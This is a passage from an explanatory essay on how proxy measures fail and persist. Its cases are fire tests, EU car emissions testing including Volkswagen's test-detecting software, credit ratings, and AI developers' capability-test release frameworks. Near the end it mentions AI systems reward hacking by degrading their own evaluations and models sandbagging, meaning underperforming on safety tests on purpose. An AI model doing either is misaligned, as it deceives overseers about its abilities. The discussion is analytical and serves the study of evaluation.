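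England deleted the British tests behind Class 0 from its guidance on 2 March 2025, as the government announced in *Approved Document B (Fire Safety)* (2024). By then the industry seldom used them. In September 2029 England will also delete the British tests of how long a wall or floor holds back a fire. BSI, which publishes the tests, stated in *The changing status of the BS 476 standard series* that the removal did not imply any fault on BSI's part. Wales has not made the same change, and the Welsh Government's *Building (Amendment) (Wales) Regulations 2025 (WGC 004/2025)* (2025) postponed even moving the British classes to an appendix. The large-scale test remains a route to approval for buildings outside the ban.

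New rules do not fix existing buildings. Apps (2026) reported in *Will the government's new remediation bill actually work?* that a committee of MPs was still taking evidence in November 2026 on a bill to speed up the removal of dangerous cladding. The bill includes criminal penalties for people who obstruct repairs, according to Law360's *UK Introduces Legislation To Speed Unsafe Cladding Repairs*.

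Class 0 had all four marks of entrenchment. Once a panel had a certificate, inquiry into it ended, and even fire investigators used the rating as a synonym for "non-combustible". Product certificates and the Building Act gave the rating weight beyond the guidance. It stayed in use for more than twenty years after Connolly's results.

### The laboratory cycle and the road

European governments wanted cars to emit less carbon dioxide (CO2) on the road, but they measured emissions in a laboratory so that every car could be tested under the same conditions. From the 1990s they used the New European Driving Cycle, in which a car ran on rollers for about 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometres at an average of 34 kilometres per hour. The car accelerated gently, at one point taking 26 seconds to go from rest to 50 kilometres per hour.

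In 2009 the European Union set binding limits on the average official CO2 emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, with penalties for exceeding them. Official emissions had been falling by about 1% a year, and after the limits were set they fell by about 3% a year. Manufacturers met the 2015 target two years early.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, compared the official figures with fuel records from drivers, company fleets and motoring magazines. Its last study of the old test cycle, *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), covered about 1.3 million cars in eight countries.

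| Year | CO2 on the road above the official figure | Data |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 8% | All sources, 2018 edition |
| 2010 | 21% | German drivers' fuel records |
| 2011 | 24% | German drivers' fuel records |
| 2014 | 38% | All sources, 2015 edition |
| 2016 | 42% | All sources, 2017 edition |
| 2017 | 39% | All sources, 2018 edition |

The 2014 figure appears in the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *ICCT*, and the 2016 figure in Wheels Within Wales' *Mileage gap widens between test and true figures*. The apparent fall in 2017 probably reflects changes in the data, since the 2018 edition shows almost no difference between the two years.

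The official average fell by 51 grams per kilometre, from 170 in 2001 to 119 in 2017. Adding each year's gap between laboratory and road emissions gives about 184 grams on the road in 2001 and 165 in 2017. That is a drop of only about 18 grams, so nearly two thirds of the official improvement appeared only in laboratory tests.

Unrepresentative drivers cannot easily explain a gap that grew almost fivefold. People who record their fuel use may not be typical, but that would bias every year's estimate in much the same way. The ICCT also found that the gap jumped when makers redesigned a model, which suggests that engineers were designing for the test. The procedure let makers start with a full battery, prepare an unusually slippery car for the measurements that set the rollers' resistance, and declare a figure up to 4% below the measured one. The review *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from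 passenger cars in Europe* estimated that such margins contributed between 10 and 20% to a total gap of about 40%. Much of the rest came from conditions the laboratory test left out, such as hills, rain and wind.

### Volkswagen

Most of the CO2 gap was legal. Volkswagen broke the law on emissions of nitrogen oxides, a different pollutant in diesel exhaust that damages the lungs.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on American roads with portable equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that emissions controls could work on the road. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars, but California's regulator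 found that the repaired cars still failed on the road. The regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency refused to approve the next year's models until Volkswagen explained the results, and in September 2015 the company admitted that it had cheated on the laboratory tests.

Software in Volkswagen's cars monitored the steering wheel, speed, air pressure and running time. During an emissions test on rollers, the wheels turn but nobody steers, so the software could recognize the test and switch the pollution controls fully on. It turned them down in normal driving. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. The company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

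For a car with this software, passing the laboratory test gave no information about emissions on the road. Repeating the test more carefully would not have helped, because the software would have detected it again. The researchers found the fraud only because they measured the same pollutant on the road, where the software did not detect a test.

### The new cycle and plug-in hybrids

The European Union had been preparing a replacement test before the scandal. From September 2017 new types of car had to be tested under the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure, and a year later all new cars did. The new cycle lasts 30 minutes, covers 23 kilometres, includes faster driving and has stricter rules on how to prepare the car. New models must also pass an on-road test for nitrogen oxides and fine particles. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen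 oxides on the road, and the EU later tightened this in stages.

The on-road test has no limit for CO2, so the CO2 figure still comes from the laboratory. The ICCT expected the new laboratory test cycle to roughly halve the gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions, but its researcher Peter Mock warned in CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) that "new loopholes" could let the gap grow again.

Manufacturers almost immediately found a loophole in the new test cycle. The limits for 2025 and 2030 were percentage cuts from the emissions cars recorded on that cycle in 2021, so higher emissions in 2021 would make the later limits easier to meet. In 2018 the European Commission reported that manufacturers, which had spent years tuning cars to produce low test results, were declaring figures on average 4.5% higher than the measured ones. The Commission responded by basing the starting point on measured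 values.

The gap did shrink, but it has since begun to widen. A later ICCT study of German drivers' records put it at about 8% for cars from 2018 and 14% for cars from 2022, excluding plug-in hybrids. The Commission now has better evidence because new cars must carry meters that record their fuel use. Its first report from these data, in 2024, found that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted about a fifth more than their official figures.

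Plug-in hybrids, which have both an engine and a battery that drivers can charge from the mains, emitted 3.5 times their official figure. For 2023 cars the campaign group Transport & Environment calculated a ratio of nearly five. The problem here is an assumption about drivers. The official figure is a weighted average:

official CO2 = U × (CO2 on battery power) + (1 − U) × (CO2 once the battery is low)

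U is the share of driving that the rules assume people do on battery power. If U is 84%, a car that emits nothing on the battery and 160 grams per kilometre on the engine has an official figure of about 26 grams. Transport & Environment estimated that owners of 2023 cars drove about 27% of their distance on electricity, which gives 117 grams. The official figure would therefore be too low by a factor of more than four even if the laboratory measured both modes perfectly.

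The EU's revised rules scheduled two cuts in the assumed share, from 2025 and from 2027. For a car with an electric range of 60 kilometres, the share would drop from over 80% to 54% and then to 34%. Carmakers have opposed the second cut.

The old cycle clearly showed three of the marks. Brochures gave its result as the car's emissions, vehicle taxes, consumer labels and the limits on makers all used the same number, and the test stayed in use despite years of evidence against it from the road. The first mark was weaker, since researchers and motoring magazines kept checking approved cars and eventually gave regulators the evidence to replace the test. The EU could now use on-board meters to judge cars by what they emit in use, but makers' compliance with the CO2 limits still depends on the laboratory figure.

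### Ratings as the definition of a safe asset

Financial regulators face a similar problem with bonds. They want banks and brokers to hold assets that will keep their value, but nobody can know in advance whether a borrower will repay. Since the early twentieth century, private agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's had sold opinions on how likely borrowers were to repay, graded from AAA down. Their ratings of companies had a good record. Since 1970, fewer than one in a hundred companies with Moody's top rating had defaulted within ten years.

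American bank regulators had used credit ratings since the 1930s, but the modern system dates from 1975, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, revised its rule on how much capital brokers must hold. Brokers have to count their securities at less than market value, in case prices fall. The SEC allowed a smaller deduction for bonds with good ratings from at least two "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". Under a later version of the rule, brokers deducted between 2% and 9% for such bonds and 15% for most others. The rule did not define this term. SEC staff instead wrote letters accepting Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch.

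Congress borrowed the phrase in 1984 to decide which mortgage securities qualified for lighter regulation, and used it again in 1989 to stop savings banks from buying risky "junk" bonds. The SEC applied it to money market funds in 1991. In 2001 bank regulators used ratings to set the capital that banks had to hold against securities backed by loans.

The 2001 rule gave banks a strong reason to want AAA ratings. A bank that held $100 of ordinary home loans needed $4 of capital. If it exchanged them for $100 of AAA securities backed by similar loans, it needed $1.60.

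### Top-rated mortgage securities

To create these securities, a bank pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the payments. The claims, called tranches, absorbed losses in a fixed order, with the AAA tranche last. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, show how this works with a pool of two loans, each with a 10% chance of default. A junior tranche loses money if either loan defaults, and a senior tranche only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche has a 1% chance of loss (0.1 × 0.1). If the two loans always default together, as they might if house prices fell, the chance is 10%.

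The rating therefore depended heavily on an estimate of how often borrowers would default at the same time, and agencies had little experience of a nationwide fall in house prices. Errors in this estimate had a larger effect when banks pooled junior tranches into new securities called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and obtained AAA ratings for most of these too. In the two-loan example, a junior tranche has a 19% chance of loss. A senior claim on two such tranches has a 0.19 × 0.19 = 3.6% chance of loss if the pools are independent, and a 19% chance if they always fail together.

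Banks also paid the agencies for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere. They knew roughly how the agencies' models worked and could adjust a pool until it just earned the grade they wanted.

According to Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's gave its top rating, AAA, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. In early 2010, only six private-sector companies in the United States had that rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's began mass downgrades in July 2007. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. The agencies downgraded 91% of American collateralized debt obligation (CDO) securities in 2008.

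Losses are better evidence of a rating's accuracy than downgrades, which are changes of opinion. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) found that AAA securities backed directly by home loans had lost only 2.3% on average by the end of 2013, though CDOs lost far more. The ratings of ordinary mortgage securities were therefore less inaccurate than the downgrades suggest. But a loss of $2.30 on $100 still exceeds the $1.60 of capital that the rule required.

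Regulation made the downgrades more harmful. When a security fell from AAA to BB, the highest "junk" grade, a bank holding it needed $16 of capital instead of $1.60 for every $100. Many banks faced this at once, when capital was scarce and buyers had disappeared.

### Taking ratings out of federal rules

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered every federal agency to review its rules for reliance on credit ratings and replace the ratings with another standard of creditworthiness. Agencies had a year to complete the review, but the changes took much longer.

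| Rule | Changed | What replaced the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds that national banks may buy | 2012 | The bank's own finding that default is unlikely |
| Capital for brokers | 2013 | The broker's own finding of minimal credit risk |
| Bank capital for loan-backed securities | 2013 | A formula based on the loans, late payments and the order of losses |
| Money market funds | 2015 | The fund's own finding of minimal credit risk |
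| Trading limits around new bond issues | 2023 | For ordinary bonds, a modelled chance of default below 0.055% |

Three of these replacements return to something close to the underlying standard and leave the regulated firm to apply it. This avoids a single point of failure, but a firm has an interest in finding its own assets safe. Small firms also lack the staff to analyse every bond. The SEC allows brokers and funds to consider ratings among other evidence, so some may make the same decisions as before with more paperwork. The other two replacements are new proxies, and banks can learn to design securities around a formula as they did around the agencies' models.

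State insurance regulators, whom the federal order did not cover, had already replaced ratings for home-loan securities in 2009 with estimates of each security's losses, which they hired the investment firm PIMCO to produce. Becker, Opp and Saidi found that the change sharply reduced the capital insurers had to hold, and that insurers then kept more of the riskiest securities. The new measure may have predicted losses better, but regulators had also made it more lenient.

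Ratings show all four marks of entrenchment. Many investors bought AAA securities without examining the loans. "Investment grade", the agencies' name for their upper categories, became the ordinary term for a safe bond. References to ratings spread through laws, fund rules and private contracts. The system also outlasted earlier failures. The agencies rated the energy company Enron investment grade until four days before its bankruptcy in 2001, and Congress responded in 2006 by creating a registration system for agencies but left the references in place. Even after Dodd-Frank, the Federal Reserve used the major agencies' ratings to decide which companies qualified when it began buying corporate bonds in the emergency of March 2020.

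## Why measures fail under pressure and why they persist: explanations since 1975

Credit ratings were practical for the Federal Reserve to use in 2020 because it was in a hurry and the agencies had already graded the companies. Fixed tests are useful even when they are inaccurate, which is partly why bad ones stay in use.

### The case for a fixed test

Kaplow treats the choice between a rule and a standard largely as a question of cost. A rule usually costs more to create, because somebody has to work out in advance what the law should require. A standard costs more to use, because people who want to comply have to guess what a court will decide, and the court then has to decide it.

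A rule therefore saves money when the same question comes up often. Suppose researching and drafting a numerical limit costs $1 million more than writing "do not drive while impaired", but each case costs $500 less to decide under the limit. The limit becomes cheaper after 2,000 cases. Courts easily hear that many drink-driving cases, but they might never hear that many about a rare kind of accident.

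Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to do what the law requires if they can find out cheaply what that is. This predictability matters a great deal to companies. A carmaker that knows the emissions test can design an engine years before anyone tests it. (The same knowledge lets it design an engine for the test.)

A fixed test also limits officials' discretion. An officer who must compare a reading with a number has less room to favour a friend, and a driver who fails the test can check the comparison. Officials who instead judge each case afterwards often depend on facts that only the company knows, such as what a safer design would have cost, and the company has a reason to distort them.

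A rule that gets some cases wrong can still be worth having if it saves enough elsewhere. But that assumes the errors stay about as common as they were when the rule was written.

### Three versions of the law

In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by controlling the amount of money in the economy. There are several ways to measure that amount, and each bank tended to choose the one whose relationship with national income had been most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property crash explained some of this, but the worst breakdowns were in the measures that banks had chosen as targets.

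At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers. In a later account, reposted on a blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and says he never expected people to use it seriously.

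Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, argued more broadly in 1976 that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples came from Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, where schools paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. They defended this by saying the agreed goal was a higher score on that test, a very clear case of people restating a requirement in the test's terms.

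Campbell also described police departments whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, including some he probably had not committed. The pressure distorted the statistic and changed how the courts punished people. Campbell took such evidence seriously but admitted that it was mostly anecdotal.

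The best-known wording comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about inspections of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She credited the idea to Keith Hoskin. Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes between them, even if nobody cheats.

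Goodhart said that regularities "tend to" collapse, and Campbell described the problem as a matter of degree. Strathern's sentence, the version people quote most often, has neither qualification, which makes it the hardest of the three to defend.

### Four ways to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the slogan combines. It calls the underlying standard the "goal".

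*Regressional* failure occurs because a proxy never matches its goal exactly. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone and gets some who are bad at basketball.

The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose an item's score is its true value plus a random error. The true value and the error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and the same variance. An item scores 3. That score is the sum of two quantities that behave identically, so the best guess is to split it equally: a true value of 1.5 and 1.5 points of luck. More generally, if the true values have variance *a* and the errors have variance *b*:

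expected true value = score × a / (a + b)

An item scoring 3 would have an expected true value of 2.4 if the error variance were a quarter of the variance in true values, and 0.75 if the error variance were three times the variance in true values.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid this effect, while *Embedded Agency* suggests it is the easiest of the four to beat, because Bayes' theorem gives the amount to discount a score. These claims are compatible, since a buyer who knows the two variances will expect to get 1.5 but still won't get 3.

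Regression to the mean may also explain part of what Goodhart saw. If a central bank picks the most stable of several relationships, some of that stability is likely to have been chance, and the relationship would probably have deteriorated more than the others even without pressure on it.

Selecting on a noisy score can still yield items that are much better than average. In the equal-variance case, the correlation between score and true value is 0.71 across all items. Among items that score above 3, roughly the top 1.7%, it falls to about 0.31, so the score is a poor guide to which of them is best. But their average true value is about 1.75, compared with zero for all items. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern "benign". For normally distributed values and errors, they prove that raising the pass mark keeps raising the expected true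 value if true values vary more than errors do, even when the two are correlated.

The result is much worse when a few errors are enormous. Suppose 10,000 products have true quality spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a test measures it perfectly except that a clerical error adds 100 points to the scores of ten random products. A buyer who takes the 1,000 highest scorers gets an average quality of about 9.5, but one who takes only the top ten gets the ten products with wrong scores, whose expected average quality is 5, the same as buying at random.

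In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) find that the correlation between score and goal can turn negative among the top scorers if very large errors are sufficiently more common than very large true values. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors also tend to accompany low true values, so raising the pass mark drives the expected true value towards its minimum.

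*Extremal* failure occurs when a relationship holds in the ordinary range but not outside it. Some wind gauges read too low in winds faster than they were built for. An engineer who uses such a gauge to predict storm damage could be accurate for years and then badly underestimate the damage from a hurricane. Sometimes the cause is a simplified model, such as a straight line fitted to the flat part of a curve. Credit-rating agencies had a version of this problem when American house prices fell.

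*Causal* failure occurs when acting on a proxy changes or bypasses its link to the goal. A developer may use a map of wind speeds to choose a site for windmills, but enough windmills will slow the wind and make the map wrong. A teacher who alters grades raises the numbers without improving what students learn. A more dangerous example is the surrogate paradox in drug trials, in which a drug improves a marker associated with better health but harms patients.

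*Adversarial* failure involves other people with their own aims. The usual example is a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, in which the British paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Volkswagen's software is a better-documented case.

The four kinds of failure often occur together, but they call for different remedies. Averaging several independent tests reduces random error, but it doesn't help if every gauge reads too low in a hurricane. A more accurate count of dead cobras would not have stopped people from breeding them for the bounty.

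### Effort moves to what somebody measures

People can undermine a measure without being dishonest. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. Because the employee's time and energy are limited, more effort on one task makes it harder to put effort into another. A bonus for the measured task therefore draws effort away from the others. For example, if a school pays teachers for their students' scores in basic skills, the teachers have a reason to spend less time encouraging curiosity or teaching clear writing.

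The model implies that the best bonus is sometimes small or zero, even for a task the employer can measure perfectly. An employee on a fixed salary may divide her time among her tasks more sensibly than one with a strong incentive to do only some of them. This assumes she will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, which is true of many teachers but not of everyone.

George Baker, another economist, later showed how to calculate the loss. He represented the goal and the measure as two arrows, one showing how much each task adds to the goal and the other how much it adds to the measured result. The loss depends on the angle between the arrows.

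Suppose that a unit of effort on test drills and a unit on writing each add one unit to a pupil's education, but only the drills raise the test score. The goal's arrow is (1, 1), the measure's arrow is (1, 0), and the angle θ between them is 45 degrees. If the cost of each task rises with the square of the effort, and the teacher does not mind risk, then:

share of the possible net benefit that the best bonus achieves = cos² θ

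The share is 100% when the arrows point the same way, 50% when they are 45 degrees apart, and zero when they are at right angles.

A high correlation does not guarantee a small angle. A shop's sales and its real value to its owner may rise together in every boom, but a bonus for sales is useful only if the manager's ways of raising sales also benefit the owner. If the easiest way is to pester customers until they stop coming back, the bonus will encourage that, however closely sales and value were correlated in the past.

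*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI systems and distinguishes two regimes. In the "Goodhart regime", a system shifts effort towards whatever its developers evaluate, and they can reduce this problem by evaluating more. In the "Campbell regime", the system is capable enough to degrade the evaluation itself, possibly faster than the developers can improve it. The paper presents its analysis of the Campbell regime as conjecture.

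### A perfect score against the wrong answers

A proxy can also be bad from the start but look perfect when people check it against another proxy. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, proves that a perfect result in such a check guarantees nothing about the underlying standard.

The proof uses a common measure of detectors called AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

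Xiao imagines items whose detector scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The proxy label is positive for every item above one half, so the detector's AUC against the proxy label is exactly 1. Now let the true label agree with the proxy label for a share *a* of the items, regardless of their scores, and be the opposite for the rest. Draw one truly positive item and one truly negative item:

- With probability a², the positive item is in the upper half and the negative one in the lower half, so the detector always ranks them correctly.
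- With probability 2a(1 − a), both are in the same half, and the detector ranks them correctly half the time.
- In the remaining cases it always ranks them wrongly.

The AUC against the true label is therefore a² + a(1 − a) = *a*, so it can be 0.9, 0.5 or 0 while the AUC against the proxy label stays at 1.

Xiao also gives a condition under which proxy results carry over, and the proof doesn't show that they usually mislead. If the scores of the truly positive items have nearly the same distribution as those of the proxy-positive items, and likewise for the negatives, the two AUCs must be close. For example, if the distributions differ in probability by at most 0.03 for one pair and 0.02 for the other, the AUCs can differ by at most 0.05. To check whether the condition holds, somebody has to label the same items both ways.

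The paper examines a filter meant to catch malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to another. The filter had an AUC of 0.998 against labels that matched the presence of a fixed phrase. On new messages, its AUC was 0.76 for separating those whose instructions two later agents carried out from those whose instructions they did not. Because the two figures come from different messages, the difference in labels may not explain the whole gap.

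### Why people keep a failing test

A test becomes more useful as more people use it. The economists W. Brian Arthur and Paul David developed this idea, called increasing returns, in the 1980s to explain why one technology can dominate a market. In Arthur's model, buyers with different tastes arrive one at a time. If one technology gets far enough ahead, perhaps by luck, even buyers who would otherwise prefer its rival choose it.

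The same reasoning applies to regulators. Suppose eleven countries all use fire test A. Each country values test A at 5 on its own merits and a better test, B, at 8. Each country also gains 0.5 for every other country that uses the same test, because it can accept that country's certificates.

| Choice | Value to each country that makes it |
|---|---|
| Stay with A along with everyone else | 5 + 10 × 0.5 = 10 |
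| Switch to B alone | 8 |
| Switch to B along with everyone else | 8 + 10 × 0.5 = 13 |

Every country would be better off if they all switched, but none has a reason to go first.

David's famous example was the QWERTY keyboard, which he thought had survived even though a faster layout existed. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later argued that the evidence for the faster layout was weak. Their criticism matters for proxies too, because a test's long survival does not prove that it is worse than the alternatives, and someone has to compare them to find out.

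Past investment also makes a test harder to replace. Trained inspectors, laboratories and decades of comparable results may be worth much less under a new test. Officials should in principle ignore money they have already spent, but this loss is a real drawback of changing. The people who would bear it know exactly what they will lose, while those who would benefit from a better test may not know that the old one is failing them.

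A proxy is harder to replace when other rules refer to it, because somebody has to find and rewrite each reference. These references also raise the stakes of passing, as bank capital rules did for credit ratings. If Campbell was right that pressure corrupts a measure, each new reference makes the proxy more likely to need replacing.

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, gave another reason that measures persist in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can seldom observe the quality of an organization's work directly, so they check its records and control systems, and the organization adapts those systems to suit the auditors. Legal endogeneity in employment law develops in a similar way. When an audited organization fails anyway, people usually demand better auditing and seldom ask whether auditing was the right method.

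Strathern found something similar in British universities, where inspectors examined the arrangements for teaching more than the education itself. In *The Tyranny of Transparency* (2000) she wrote that audits appeared to test academics' performance, but "everyone knows" that they tested how amenable academics were to being audited. People can know that a proxy doesn't measure what it is supposed to and still work to do well on it, because their funding or reputation depends on the result.

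Power nevertheless suggested that government by metrics would soon run its course. Newfield (2015), in *The Limits of the Numerical*, calls this the only false note he found in Power's book, and adds that Power explained elsewhere in it why this optimism would prove wrong.

Fixed tests also protect officials from blame, so keeping one may be the safest choice for an official's career even when a new test would save more lives. If she approves a product that passed the usual test and it then kills someone, she can say that she followed the procedure. If she had introduced a new test that halved the number of deaths, she could still be blamed for each remaining death, and nobody could identify the people she had saved.

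In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), Campbell warned that a government that has committed itself in advance to the success of its reforms "cannot tolerate learning of failure". Goodhart likewise observed that authorities want to show they have met their own targets and may overlook manipulation that helps them do so. A regulator in that position has little reason to check whether its measure has diverged from what it is meant to track.

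Campbell's remedy was for politicians to justify a programme by the seriousness of the problem and to promise another attempt if the first one failed. Critics replied that officials and staff will not put much effort into a programme that its leaders doubt. That worry is reasonable for a new school programme but seems weaker for a test, since laboratory staff can measure something carefully without believing that their test is the best one available.

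### Does every measure fail?

The claim that every measure fails can mean two things. The first is that the highest scores overstate what they measure. This is true of every imperfect test with independent random errors, but it is often harmless because items with high scores are still better on average. The second is that pursuing the score stops serving the goal. This happens often enough to worry about, but not always.

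Measures do not always fail under pressure. Governments have attached heavy penalties to the blood alcohol limit for decades, and it is still a good guide to crash risk. Viral load has also held up well as a basis for approving HIV drugs. Nor is pressure the only cause of failure. In bowel cancer, the link between disease progression and survival weakened although nobody needed to game it.

Published examples probably make failure look more common than it is, because a teacher who gives away test answers attracts more attention than a measure that works for forty years. Campbell thought the American census and cost-of-living index were relatively resistant to distortion and wanted researchers to find out why. He suspected that the census was reliable partly because politicians had made little use of it. Chicago's elections had far more safeguards, but he trusted the city's voting figures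 less because jobs and money had always depended on them.

The theory and the cases suggest several conditions under which a proxy is likely to survive:

- The practical ways of improving the result also serve the goal. A driver can lower a breath reading mainly by drinking less or waiting longer. In Baker's terms, the angle between the measure and the goal is small.
- The pass mark lies in a range where somebody has checked the relationship, and very large errors are rare.
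- The rewards for passing are modest compared with the cost of gaming the test. If the rewards have to be large, the parts of the goal that the test leaves out need some other protection.
- Somebody measures the goal itself from time to time, on the same items, and does not depend on the test's success. In Texarkana an outside evaluator discovered what the contractors were doing.
- Somebody has both the authority to change the test and something to put in its place.

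A proxy may survive without meeting all of these conditions. For example, a measure that is hard to manipulate needs fewer outside checks. Using several measures may help, as Campbell assumed, because errors that differ between tests partly cancel out. But if all the tests ignore the same part of the goal, people can pass them all and still neglect that part.

Direct checks on the goal matter most because only they can show whether the other conditions still hold. They are also tempting to cut, because while a proxy works well, each check costs money and confirms what everyone already believes. An agency that stops checking will notice no difference until the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes.

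## AI developers adopt capability tests as conditions for release, 2023–2026

Nobody can check directly whether an AI model will cause a catastrophe. Road safety researchers can count crashes and drug researchers can count deaths, but the disasters that AI developers most want to prevent have never happened. Researchers also cannot run the obvious experiment, which would be to ask people without relevant expertise to produce and release a biological weapon, give only some of them the model, and compare how often the two groups succeeded. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea behind the first AI safety frameworks, describes this experiment in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

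Even that experiment would cover only one threat. The claim that a model will not cause a catastrophe covers everything anyone might do with it, including stealing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and retraining it to stop refusing requests. Developers can't verify that claim from the model's design either, because a model acquires its abilities during training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called predicting these abilities "a fun guessing game" (quoted in Barnett and Thiergart, *Declare and Justify*, 2024).

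Developers therefore turned to the narrower question of whether a model can do certain dangerous things. A model that cannot help anyone make a weapon will not cause a catastrophe in that way.

### The first frameworks

Anthropic adopted the first policy of this kind in September 2023 (Anthropic 2023). The policy defined a catastrophe as harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. It set out "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to add much risk.

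A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at 50% of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. Both criteria are capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer has said stronger safeguards are needed. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model approached level 3 before the company had the required protection against theft.

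It is hard to say what the 50% figure means for the public. IAPS's policy paper *Responsible Scaling* makes this complaint about the version Anthropic used for Claude 3, under which a model reached the threshold if it succeeded at least 10% of the time on half the tasks. A model could do that with an average success rate of only 5%, so the threshold was cautious, but it gave no estimate of the chance of a disaster.

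Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training computation, adjusted for better methods) and every three months. It aimed to make the tests trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which danger would begin. For example, if danger began at 600 units, the tests should trigger at 100. A model at 99 units would not trigger them, but the next test would come by 396 units, well short of 600. This safety margin is reliable only if the developer knows the level at which danger begins.

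OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published frameworks of their own. Karnofsky compares the early versions:

| Developer | Thresholds | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | AI Safety Levels | Pause training or delay release until the protections for that level are ready |
| OpenAI, 2023 | "Low" to "critical" in four categories of risk | Release only at "medium" or below, and develop further only at "high" or below |
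| Google DeepMind, 2024 | "Critical Capability Levels" | Choose protections case by case, and hold back the model or add precautions if they are not ready |

OpenAI took a model's safeguards into account when scoring it. Anthropic excluded safety training when it assigned a model's safety level, because someone who stole the model could remove that training for less than 1% of the model's training cost.

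### From a threat to a verdict

Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, set out the reasoning that these frameworks share. For biological weapons it goes roughly like this:

1. Evaluators name a threat, such as a novice using the model to produce a known pathogen.
2. They ask biologists which abilities the threat requires. One might be working out why a laboratory procedure failed.
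3. They design proxy tasks that call for the same abilities but are safe to set, such as written questions or work with a harmless organism.
4. They try hard to make the model succeed, by giving it tools, rewording the instructions or training it further. Researchers call this elicitation.
5. If the model succeeds, the developer holds it back until better protections are in place. If it fails, the developer goes ahead.

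In these tests, failure is reassuring. The argument for release is that a model able to carry out the threat would also complete the tasks, and this model did not complete them, so it cannot carry out the threat. The logic is valid, but the conclusion depends on three assumptions.

**The evaluators have thought of every serious threat.** A test for biological weapons gives no information about a danger nobody listed.

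A model's failure on the tasks shows that it can't reach the end they lead to only if they are necessary steps. An AI system acting on its own might find another route that no human would take.

The assumption that evaluators have drawn out a model's best performance has already failed in practice. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. When another team gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

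The third assumption is easier to defend when the danger comes from people misusing a model. Evaluators then only need to be better than attackers at getting dangerous help from the model, and they have some advantages, such as access to versions without safety training. They lose those advantages if someone steals the weights. When the danger is a model acting on its own, evaluators have to find something close to the limit of its abilities. The model might also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to show that elicitation is good enough in this case.

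Developers also use tests of current models to decide whether to train more capable ones. They must assume that milder "precursor" abilities appear before the dangerous ones, early enough for a scheduled test to detect them. But a single change in training could produce both at the same time. Developers must also track everything that makes models more capable, including better data and algorithms, and forecast its effect. Anthropic's fourfold interval and sixfold margin depended on both the assumption and the forecasts.

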